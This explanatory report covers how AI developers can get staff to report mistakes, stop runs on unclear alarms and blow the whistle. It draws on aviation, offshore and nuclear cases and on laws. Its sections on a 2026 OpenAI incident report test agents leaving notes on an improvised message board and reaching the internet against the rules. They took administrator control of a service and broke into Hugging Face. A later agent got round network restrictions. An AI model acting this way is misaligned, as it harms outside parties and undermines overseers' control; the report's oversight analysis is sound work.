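A 40% fall in logged mistakes after a bonus is introduced could mean that staff are making fewer mistakes or only that they are reporting fewer. Auditors can distinguish the two by checking what share of the mistakes they find are in the staff log. A share that was 60% before the bonus would stay at 60% if staff are making fewer mistakes, but would fall to 36% if they are only reporting fewer. With 50 audited mistakes in each period, a drop that large would occur by chance only about one time in 60. A single team would probably make too few mistakes for this comparison, so the developer would have to combine results from many teams.

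The estimate will be too low if staff hide mistakes from the auditors as well, for example by deleting the evidence. To check for this, the security team could plant harmless dummy passwords where staff are likely to find them and count how many they report. The auditors' pay should not depend on how many mistakes they find.

Other changes, such as new security software, could also reduce mistakes during the same months, so the developer should choose at random which teams get the bonus first and compare them with the teams still waiting. Staff may also report more honestly because they know auditors are checking, so a good result would support a bonus combined with audits. If the developer then stopped the audits, it would have no evidence that the bonus still worked.

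## Will staff stop a run when the signs are unclear?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that carries out long tasks with software tools.) OpenAI staff had noticed odd behaviour in late May and again on 27 June, but the activity continued. This is the best-documented case of staff at an AI developer deciding whether to stop a run when the evidence was unclear, although most of the details come from OpenAI.

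### OpenAI's decisions from May to July 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline of the incident. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents with separate tasks left notes for each other. The team also saw agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. They recognised that the agents were using the message board and moving through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. OpenAI gave no reason for this advice. Behaviour resembling an attack may have seemed normal during a test of hacking ability.

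A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the software service that held the message board. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the flaws they had found. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or what it meant. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

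OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. After another alert on 19 July, staff stopped the ExploitGym runs, and on 20 July they linked the activity to Hugging Face. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

The decision to restart on 7 July may have mattered more than the advice on 27 June. Stopping in June would have helped only if staff had found out what the agents were doing before restarting the evaluation. Staff did stop it in July, but the people who approved the restart lacked information that some of their colleagues had held for weeks.

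One team at OpenAI knew of the warning signs in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* omits this distinction and states that OpenAI "knew" in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* fits the timeline better because it concluded that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

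OpenAI has been inconsistent about how far it was at fault. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but in its summary of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should" have. Outside experts were harsher. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security specialist Jake Williams said OpenAI was negligent not to add monitoring once it knew what the agents were targeting. He was judging with knowledge of the outcome that the people on call in June did not have.

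### Warnings from employees

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the breach, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated New York Times story. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees said no extra security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them.

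Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that similar warnings began before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Five people told Reuters that staff had raised concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

These accounts come from unnamed people and don't show what the on-call staff were thinking on 27 June. There is also no public evidence that pay influenced the advice. Schedule pressure can discourage an engineer from stopping a test even without a bonus, because if she has heard that tests must finish on time, she can guess how her managers will react.

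OpenAI has also taken an internal model offline after it misbehaved, even though staff found it useful. The blogger thezvi praised this decision in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. But the problems in that case were severe and the company had recognised them, whereas the responders in June had only an alert and their own interpretation of it.

### The new stop rule and the September incident

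In June, the staff on call had apparently needed a reason to stop an experiment. After the breach, OpenAI made pausing the default response to the most severe alerts. Its monitoring system now pages security and research staff about these alerts at any hour, and they may end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

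OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and began work on tools that stop an evaluation if nobody responds when paged. In September it gave researchers a way to report misbehaving models to senior safety leaders, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. If this had existed earlier, it might have brought the observations from late May to the people who needed them in July.

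An early test of the new arrangements went badly. On 20 September an agent in a training run got round the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged this after about 15 minutes, and a person began examining the alert three minutes later, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff stopped it by hand only about two and a half hours later, according to Dalmacija Danas' Croatian report *OpenAI zaustavio rad na najnaprednijim AI modelima*. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) gives the same times.

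That was far longer than 30 minutes, but the deadline applies only to the most severe alerts, so it is of little use if staff or software misjudge how severe an alert is. OpenAI found that its monitoring had rated some incidents of this kind too low. Mediafax also reported that reviewers had misread some alerts. When an agent did not get the information it was looking for, they concluded that it had failed to reach the outside service, although its requests had gone through.

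OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and other use of its most advanced models wherever they had access to tools. The upgrades it had made after July had proved insufficient, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). By November it required a safety review before a model could move from one stage of development to the next, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Work stops at those points unless somebody approves the next step, so nobody has to be brave enough to call a stop. Somebody still has to act if an alarm goes off in the middle of a run.

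### What a stop costs the person who orders it

A calculation with invented numbers shows why that person might hesitate even if she is conscientious and the company truly wants her to stop. Suppose an engineer on call sees an alarm. There is a 2% chance that a model has really escaped, which would cost the company $100 million. Stopping the run prevents that loss but costs $0.5 million. On average, stopping is worth this much to the company:

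2% × $100 million − $0.5 million = $1.5 million

The engineer's own position is different. If the alarm is false, she loses $20,000 in standing, counting slower promotion and smaller raises as money. If the escape is real, she gets credit only half the time, because it is hard to prove that a disaster would have happened. If she lets the run continue, she expects $1,000 of blame on average. She gains by stopping only if

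2% × 50% × credit − 98% × $20,000 > −$1,000

The credit for a single good decision therefore has to be worth more than $1.86 million, which is more than a year of average stock pay at OpenAI.

The employer can get the same result by covering most of what she loses after a false alarm. Even with no credit, she would gain by stopping if the employer covered about $19,000 of her $20,000 loss. If the employer paid cash in both cases, the average cost would be the same, about $18,600 per stop. But most of her loss is in standing, which an employer can often protect at little cost, for example by telling managers that a sensible stop must not lower anyone's rating.

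Some alarms are more worrying than others, so it also matters how likely an escape must be before she stops. The company gains from stopping once the chance of an escape is above 0.5%. Suppose her $1,000 of expected blame comes from a 2% chance of a real escape, which would bring her $50,000 of blame. The table shows when she would gain from stopping.

| What the employer does | Chance of a real escape above which she gains by stopping |
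|---|---|
| Nothing | 29% |
| Gives credit worth $1.86 million for a real catch | 2% |
| Covers about $19,000 of her loss after a false alarm | 2% |
| Gives credit worth $7.86 million for a real catch | 0.5% |
| Covers all but $250 of her loss after a false alarm | 0.5% |

If the employer does nothing, stopping the run leaves her worse off whenever the chance is between 0.5% and 29%, even though the company wants her to stop. Most unclear alarms probably fall in that range.

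### Which payment is easier to abuse

A reward of $1.86 million for a real catch is easier to abuse. An engineer who helps set up evaluations could leave a small gap in the network restrictions and then report that an agent had used it. She could also wait for a minor problem to become serious enough to earn the reward. These tricks are hard to detect because the escape would be real. Several people usually contribute to a catch, so they would argue about who deserved the money, and some might keep information from colleagues to strengthen their own claim.

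Covering her loss from a false alarm gives her little reason to fake a stop, but she might still stop a rival's project out of spite, or stop runs too readily because she loses nothing by it. Each unnecessary stop wastes $0.5 million, but it is recorded under her name, so a manager can ask why she has stopped six runs when her colleagues have stopped one each. The employer should also leave her with a small burden, such as spending an hour writing down her reasons. Otherwise, even the slightest risk of blame for letting a run continue would make her stop it.

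A short pause costs less than a full stop and helps more than either payment. If the $0.5 million represents two days of lost work, a half-hour pause costs about $5,200. When half an hour is enough to tell whether the alarm is false, pausing is worthwhile for the company even if the chance of an escape is only one in 10,000. Colleagues are also less likely to resent a short delay. OpenAI's 30-minute rule lets the activity continue while staff investigate. Pausing first would often cost little more, although some runs may be difficult to resume.

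This assumes that the company wants the run stopped. In July, Hugging Face bore part of the harm. If other companies suffered $80 million of the $100 million loss and never recovered it from OpenAI, a stop would save OpenAI only $0.4 million on average, less than the $0.5 million it costs. An engineer whose pay and standing perfectly reflected her employer's interests would let the run continue.

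### Pilots who land anyway

Airline pilots face a similar choice, and there are far better records of what they do. By the time an aircraft is 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud, or 500 feet in clear weather, it should be on the right path, at the right speed and ready to land. If it isn't, the approach is unstable, and most airlines require the pilots to climb away and try again, which is called a go-around.

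The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit research organisation, studied how pilots decide whether to break off a landing and go around in its *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017). About 3% to 4% of approaches were unstable, and pilots went around in only about 3% of those cases and landed in the rest. The Foundation judged that a go-around could have prevented 83% of the accidents in which an aircraft ran off the runway.

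Pilots have continued many unstable approaches and landed safely, so they come to think the rule is stricter than it needs to be. In the Foundation's survey of more than 2,000 pilots, many considered the criteria unrealistic, and airline managers often did little when crews ignored them. Pay is a poor explanation for continuing, since pilots do not normally lose money by going around. Authority is not the main problem either, because the pilots are in control and the rules require them to act at a clear threshold.

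The pilots may be partly right, because most unstable approaches end safely and go-arounds can be dangerous too. The Foundation found that about one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, partly because crews seldom practise them. It recommended simpler criteria and a lower height for the final decision, which would bring the rule closer to what experienced pilots find reasonable.

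OpenAI's 30-minute limit could suffer the same fate if staff get used to declaring severe alerts false within a few minutes.

### Delay on offshore platforms

People hesitated during the Piper Alpha disaster even though the signs were much clearer. On 6 July 1988 an explosion set fire to this North Sea oil platform, and 167 people died. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, kept pumping oil into a shared pipeline system, and the pressure helped push oil back towards the fire. Claymore's manager kept production going for about an hour while he tried to consult his company onshore, although a senior colleague repeatedly urged him to stop.

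A shutdown would have been expensive, but Lord Cullen's public inquiry (1990) emphasised that the managers of the neighbouring platforms were poorly prepared for an emergency on a platform connected to theirs. Cullen recommended exercises in which managers practised making decisions in emergencies. It is uncertain how many lives an earlier shutdown would have saved, because ruptured gas pipelines soon made the fire far worse.

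On the Deepwater Horizon in 2010, every worker officially had the right to stop unsafe work. BP's internal investigation found that pressure readings had indicated trouble for about 40 minutes before the crew acted to control the well. The crew seem to have misunderstood the readings rather than knowingly taken a risk, so a stronger right to stop would have made little difference to the delay. Transocean's safety bonuses are an even less likely cause of it, because they went mostly to executives ashore.

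The US Coast Guard's investigation found confusion after the explosion about whether the captain or the installation manager was in charge, which may have delayed the order to disconnect the rig from the well. About seven minutes passed before a supervisor pressed the disconnect button, and by then it no longer worked.

The rig's chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, testified that the general alarm no longer sounded automatically because managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. Transocean replied that a crew member could still sound it by hand and that this was an accepted way to run the system. Under both accounts, someone had to notice the danger and decide to sound the alarm.

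### Incentives to keep a reactor running

Some US state authorities used to link power companies' income to how much electricity their nuclear reactors produced. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees reactor safety, warned about such schemes in a July 1991 policy statement. It was particularly concerned about sharp thresholds between rewards and penalties and measuring performance over short periods.

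Suppose a company loses $10 million if its reactor runs for fewer than 292 days in a year. If in December it is on course for 293 days, a two-day shutdown to check an unusual reading would cost it $10 million plus the lost electricity sales. If it were on course for 310 days, the same shutdown would cost only the lost sales. A launch bonus with a fixed deadline has the same flaw at an AI developer, because it makes stopping most expensive just before the deadline.

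The NRC was warning of a risk and had not found that anyone had kept an unsafe reactor running. Its statement also concerned companies' income rather than employees' pay. Later evidence suggests that the danger is smaller than the warning implies. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman studied American reactors that regulated utilities sold to independent companies. The new owners earned more from every extra hour of operation, so they had stronger reasons to keep the reactors running. Output rose, but safety did not get worse, and by some measures it improved.

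Careful operation also prevents expensive breakdowns, which may explain part of this result. In addition, reactor operators have relatively little freedom to continue when something is wrong. Their licence lists the equipment that must work and how many hours they have to repair it or shut down, and automatic systems stop the reactor if critical measurements leave their limits. A financial reason to continue has less influence on operators when the threshold for stopping has been set in advance.

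Stopping becomes difficult again when no written limit fits the situation. In late 2001, NRC staff suspected dangerous cracks at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by 31 December. The owner wanted to wait for a planned stop in the spring, and they agreed to shut it down on 16 February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to contain the pressure.

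The NRC's Inspector General concluded that concern about the cost to the owner had influenced the delay. He also found that the agency had in effect required absolute proof of a problem before it would order a shutdown. NRC staff had no bonus at stake, but they were reluctant to impose a large cost on weak evidence. The same reluctance may be the simplest explanation for a decision like the one on 27 June.

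### Whether staff use their stop authority

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the American offshore regulator issued a 2013 rule that requires oil companies to let everyone on a platform stop work that poses an imminent risk of serious harm, without fear of reprisal. The companies must also name one person who has ultimate authority over work on the platform and decides when stopped work can resume. OpenAI similarly plans to define who can stop a run and who can restart it.

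People who have this authority don't always use it. In 2011 Ragain and colleagues, consultants who sell safety training, reported on a large survey of industrial workers. The workers said they intervened in only about two in five of the unsafe acts they noticed, often keeping quiet because the other person might become defensive or angry. The figure relies on workers' memories, and the consultants had an interest in finding a problem, but the survey suggests that the engineer's fear of annoying a colleague is widespread.

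Weber and colleagues (2018) interviewed workers who had the right to stop work, and titled the paper with one worker's remark, *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) observed workers and found that they rarely faced a simple choice between stopping and continuing. Instead, the workers slowed down, changed the method or did another task first while they sorted out the problem.

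A count of formal stops can therefore make staff look more passive than they are. Instead of stopping a run, the on-call engineer may be able to cut its network access or limit what the agents can do. A developer that recognises only complete stops may discourage these less disruptive precautions. But partial measures can also lead staff to think a run is safe when it isn't. In July OpenAI closed the flaws it knew about, and the agents found others within a day or so.

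### Testing the explanations

The cases fit several explanations for why people fail to stop. Pay has the weakest support, because pilots and NRC staff hesitated without any money at stake, and reactors did not become less safe when their owners earned more by running them. Pay can't be ruled out, though, because no study has varied the pay of people who can stop an AI run, and AI staff can hold millions of dollars in equity, which few other workers do. Unclear thresholds and habituation to alarms fit more of the evidence. Lack of authority matters mainly when people have to find out who is in charge before they can stop.

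A developer could investigate this with its own alarms and drills. The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What the developer would see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Pay | Staff stop less often just before a launch, bonus date or share sale, especially if they have a lot of equity |
| Authority | Staff with written permission to stop act faster than staff who have to ask |
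| Unclear thresholds | Experienced colleagues who read the same case file disagree about whether to stop |
| Habituation | Staff stop less often after several false alarms from the same monitor |

Staff would log every serious alarm, even if they let the run continue. Each entry should record what they knew, how likely they thought a real escape was, whom they consulted, what they decided and why. They have to write it before anyone learns the outcome because, as in a blameless review, what matters is what they knew at the time.

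Managers would have to accept that most stops will turn out to be false alarms. If every stop follows an alarm with a 2% chance of being real, 49 out of 50 stops will be false alarms on average. There is a 36% chance that none of the 50 will involve a real escape, even if every stop was the right decision. Using the earlier numbers, those 50 stops cost $25 million and prevent $100 million in losses on average. If nearly all of a team's stops turn out to involve real escapes, the team is probably stopping runs far too late.

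Real alarms are too rare to show whether a change in procedure works, but drills can test it. The developer could give staff on some shifts, chosen at random, written authority to stop a run, and require staff on the other shifts to ask a manager first. If written authority raised the share of drills in which staff stop the run from 30% to 60%, the developer would need about 40 drills under each rule to detect the difference reliably. At one drill a week, those 80 drills would take about a year and a half. Other drills could test whether staff pass on warnings, for example by showing one team a worrying sign and checking whether the person who approves a restart two weeks later has heard about it.

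People who suspect a drill may stop more readily than they would in a real run. The developer can check for this by comparing decisions in drills with logged decisions about real alarms of similar severity. It should also occasionally let a drill interrupt real work, so that the test includes the main reasons people don't stop, which are the expense and the annoyance to others.

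## Do reporting channels and cash rewards bring hidden problems to light?

An AI developer can use a drill to check whether its staff stop a run, but not to find out whether a manager skipped a safety test last spring. Often only two or three people know about such a lapse, and nobody else finds out unless one of them reports it. Employers and governments encourage whistleblowers by protecting them from retaliation, hiding their names and sometimes paying them. There is reasonable evidence from outside AI that these methods expose hidden problems. Cash rewards are hard to use in AI safety, though, because governments usually pay them out of fines, and much of what worries safety staff is legal.

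### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and nearly hit the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to send confessions to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over the reports. NASA has no power to punish pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. It handles them as follows:

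1. A pilot describes what happened and puts her name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. At least two analysts with aviation experience read the report, and they may phone her with questions.
3. If they find an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can fix it, without naming her.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to her as proof that she reported. It keeps no copy.
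5. Analysts delete names and blur dates, times and other details that could identify her, then add the report to a public database.

The FAA does not use these reports to punish the people who sent them. If it learns of a violation another way, such as from radar, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot sent her report within ten days and had no other violation on record in the previous five years. The violation must also have been unintentional and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. The waiver binds only the FAA, so an airline can still discipline the pilot.

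The number of reports suggests that people will admit mistakes when it is safe, but nobody knows how many accidents the system has prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, NASA warns against using the database to estimate how common a problem is. Pilots also have the most to gain from reporting errors that the FAA might discover anyway, since the waiver doesn't help them if nobody else would notice the error.

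Reports would be harder to keep anonymous in an AI version of the aviation reporting system. Thousands of crews fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports, so a report without a name or an exact date could come from any of them. If only four people know about a flaw in the monitoring of the model weights, a report about it must come from one of them. The organisation that collected such reports would also hold a list of weaknesses at several developers, which would be valuable to spies.

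### Hotlines inside companies

Most large companies also have an internal channel, usually a phone line or website that passes reports to management and lets the sender stay anonymous. Since 2002, American law has required listed companies to provide one for accounting complaints, so the requirement now applies to Anthropic.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. More than half (54.9%) concerned matters such as harassment and discrimination, while 8.1% concerned workplace safety and only 0.7% concerned accounting. Companies that received more reports later had fewer government fines and serious lawsuits, and the amounts were smaller.

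The two researchers gave the size of the effect in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), which describes an earlier version of the study with just over 900 companies. They compared companies whose use of the channel differed by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a group varies.

| Companies that used the channel more | Next year | Next three years |
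|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

A company that normally pays $10 million in settlements over three years would therefore save about $2 million. The hotline may not account for all of the savings, because good managers may both encourage reports and give people less reason to sue. Companies whose rules shielded managers from shareholders used their channels less, which fits that explanation. Still, if more reports meant more wrongdoing, the busier channels should have preceded more lawsuits. A lack of hotline reports should therefore not reassure an AI developer's board.

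The study is less informative about hard-to-verify safety work. A manager who receives a harassment complaint can interview witnesses, but checking a claim that an evaluation was too easy may take weeks of expert work. None of the published figures separates reports that are this hard to check from the rest.

### What AI developers promise

OpenAI had an anonymous "integrity hotline" by June 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns, which prohibits retaliation and states that staff may go to government agencies. In the 2024 and 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously. Reports about the executive responsible for the policy could go to the board. Google's public code of conduct prohibits retaliation against staff who report violations,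 but it is not specific to AI.

The examples of a healthy risk culture in the EU's Code of Practice include a developer reminding staff of its whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against people who give the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks.

Staff can't easily test such promises in advance, and the people who decide whether a dismissal was retaliation usually work for the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. An outsider can't tell who is right, and neither, probably, can a colleague deciding whether to object to the next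 launch.

### The law in California, Europe and Washington

Laws can move that decision to a court. The table compares two that are in force with the main proposal in the US Congress.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Still pending in November 2026 |
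| Who is protected | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work | Current and former staff and contractors |
| Dangers that break no law | Yes, if catastrophic | Mostly no | Some |
| Cash award | No | No | No |

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, protects safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Staff may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous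 internal channel and give the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation.

The engineer who guards the model weights probably counts as safety staff under this law. A product engineer who notices the same danger may not, and would then have to rely on California's general protection for people who report lawbreaking.

The EU directive covers far more people. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, every organisation with at least 50 staff must have an internal channel. Employees can also go directly to the authorities, and the EU's AI Office opened an online channel for reports in November 2025. An employer that punishes someone after a report must prove it had another reason. But the directive protects only reports about breaches of EU law, or about conduct that defeats the purpose of that law. An engineer in San Francisco could write to the AI Office, but she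 would probably struggle to enforce European protection against her American employer.

The US bill would protect staff who report security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it without a formal vote. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and supporters from both parties would have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

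Congress could also weaken California's SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would bar states from imposing risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. Whistleblower protection is not on that list. But SB 53 also protects people who report breaches of the state's transparency rules, so without those rules there would be fewer problems that staff could safely report.

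### Paying people to come forward

None of these laws pays anyone for a report. Supporters of cash rewards say protection isn't enough, because a whistleblower's career can suffer even if she wins in court. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of the cases where the whistleblower was a named employee, that person claimed to have lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

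The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, has paid whistleblowers under a 2010 law. If someone voluntarily provides original information that leads to more than $1 million in sanctions, the SEC awards them 10% to 30% of the money it collects. In the year to September 2023, it paid nearly $600 million to 68 people, including one award of $279 million. It received more than 18,000 tips that year, about 270 for each person paid, although most awards concern tips from earlier years.

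The much older False Claims Act allows a private person to sue a company that has cheated the US government and keep part of what the government recovers, usually 15% to 30%. Dyck and colleagues used it to test whether money affects how often employees reveal fraud. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, where such rewards are common because the government pays many of the bills, and 14% in industries where the rewards were seldom available. The gap is large, though health care differs from other industries in many other ways that may explain part of it.

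Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied these lawsuits in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*. When whistleblowers could expect more money, they filed more suits. The government also spent longer investigating the suits and joined a larger share of them as a party, and a larger share ended in settlement.

### Three fears about cash

The last finding suggests that larger rewards did not mainly attract people with weak cases. If they had, the government would probably have joined a smaller share of the suits. A settlement doesn't prove guilt, because companies sometimes pay to end a case, but government lawyers have little reason to spend longer on hopeless ones. Both programmes also pay only when the government recovers money, so an invented claim normally earns nothing. An AI developer that paid staff for every report would lack that safeguard.

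Critics also fear that employees will save their evidence for the government and let a problem grow that their manager might have fixed. As one sign of this, Stubben and Welch found that the share of internal reports that concerned accounting fell after the 2010 law introduced the SEC's rewards. But the share was already tiny, and it could have fallen just because people reported more of other things. The SEC also encourages employees to report internally first. If an employee does so and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her report as if it had arrived on the day she reported internally, and using the internal channel can increase her award. In its annual reports from around 2020, the SEC said that at least three-quarters of the insiders who received awards had first raised their concerns inside the company.

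Kesselheim and colleagues (2010) found much the same when they interviewed 26 people who had sued drug companies under the False Claims Act. Of the 22 who had worked for the companies they sued, 18 had first tried to fix the problem internally. Both findings come from people whose cases succeeded, so they may undercount people who went straight to the government, if those people brought weaker cases. Still, successful whistleblowers seem to go outside the company mostly after their managers have failed to act.

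The remaining fear is that money displaces a sense of duty, as small payments may have done in the Haifa experiments. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) tested this with a laboratory experiment in which employees could report lawbreaking that helped their firm and harmed the public. Rewards made reports considerably more likely and did little to displace other motives. In Feldman and Lobel's (2010) surveys of American employees about imagined cases, however, offering money sometimes led to less reporting. Imagined choices are weaker evidence than choices with real money, and real awards are often in the millions, far above the small sums most likely to displace duty.

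Butler and colleagues also varied whether members of the public could judge the employee. Being judged made the employee more likely to report when the public could see how much harm the lawbreaking did, and less likely when they could not. This is a problem for AI safety because, while most people can understand why a false invoice is wrong, few can tell whether a weakened evaluation matters. A safety researcher who reports one may therefore expect more blame than thanks.

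### No fine to share

Rewards paid out of fines depend on a government finding a violation and collecting money for it. Staff at AI developers often worry about other things, such as a model whose reasoning nobody can follow or an evaluation that resumes before anyone understands why the last alarm went off. Sayidali and colleagues noted that signers of the 2024 Right to Warn letter feared risks that were not yet illegal. If a danger breaks no law, there is no fine from which to pay a 30% reward.

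Even when a developer breaks an AI safety law, the fine may be too small for a whistleblower's share to cover her losses. The engineer with unvested equity expected to lose $3 million by speaking out. At the highest award rate of 30%, the fine would have to be at least $10 million to make up for that, even if she were certain to receive an award. If her share were 20% and the chance of a fine were one in ten, the fine would have to be $150 million. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The EU can fine developers far more under the AI Act, but it does not pay whistleblowers a share.

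Securities law covers some of the gap. A developer that tells investors its models are secure while hiding a theft may be committing fraud, and the SEC could then pay the person who reported it. This gives employees a financial reason to report a lie about safety, but not a danger the company has openly accepted. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to give up their right to such awards, so some people in the industry evidently valued them.

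A government or foundation could instead pay rewards from a fixed fund, based on how serious the danger was. The fund's judges would have to estimate how likely a disaster had been, usually when none had happened, and they would need access to the developer's secrets to do so. The fund could more easily cover legal fees and lost salary for anyone who reported in good faith, because those amounts are easy to check and people wouldn't profit from exaggerating the danger.

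### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October. The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story.

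During the summer, the three had argued inside OpenAI against new designs that would make a model's reasoning harder for people to read. Balesni helped write a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, which resembled one by Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. OpenAI assigned Korbak to work with METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs.

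On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. Within weeks, OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three at the same hour.

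Both sides accept most of this. They disagree about what it meant:

| Question | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They broke clear rules on sensitive information | Korbak and Balesni believe it was for their safety work |
| Did they share secrets? | They mishandled sensitive information | They never gave confidential information to outsiders |
| Could they talk to outside evaluators? | Yes, but Signal was not an approved channel | Yes, and it was part of their work |
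| Did OpenAI explain its reasons? | It generally keeps employment matters private | They received no written explanation |

In a statement on 9 October, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduced, OpenAI said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had discussed in their public letter. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, the company later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no details.

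Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Greenblatt was working for METR, so this may refer to the same Signal chats. Balesni said the company had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt. The Associated Press reported the researchers' claim that he had removed sensitive details first. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

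Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang had done wrong. If her account is complete, OpenAI dismissed her over a mistake she had reported herself, which is the kind of dismissal no-blame reporting is meant to prevent.

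The public evidence does not settle the matter. The deleted messages might have shown a leak or cleared the researchers, but nobody can check now. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security precaution, and many people in Silicon Valley use them, but a company investigating a leak has good reason to dislike them. OpenAI may also hold evidence that it hasn't published.

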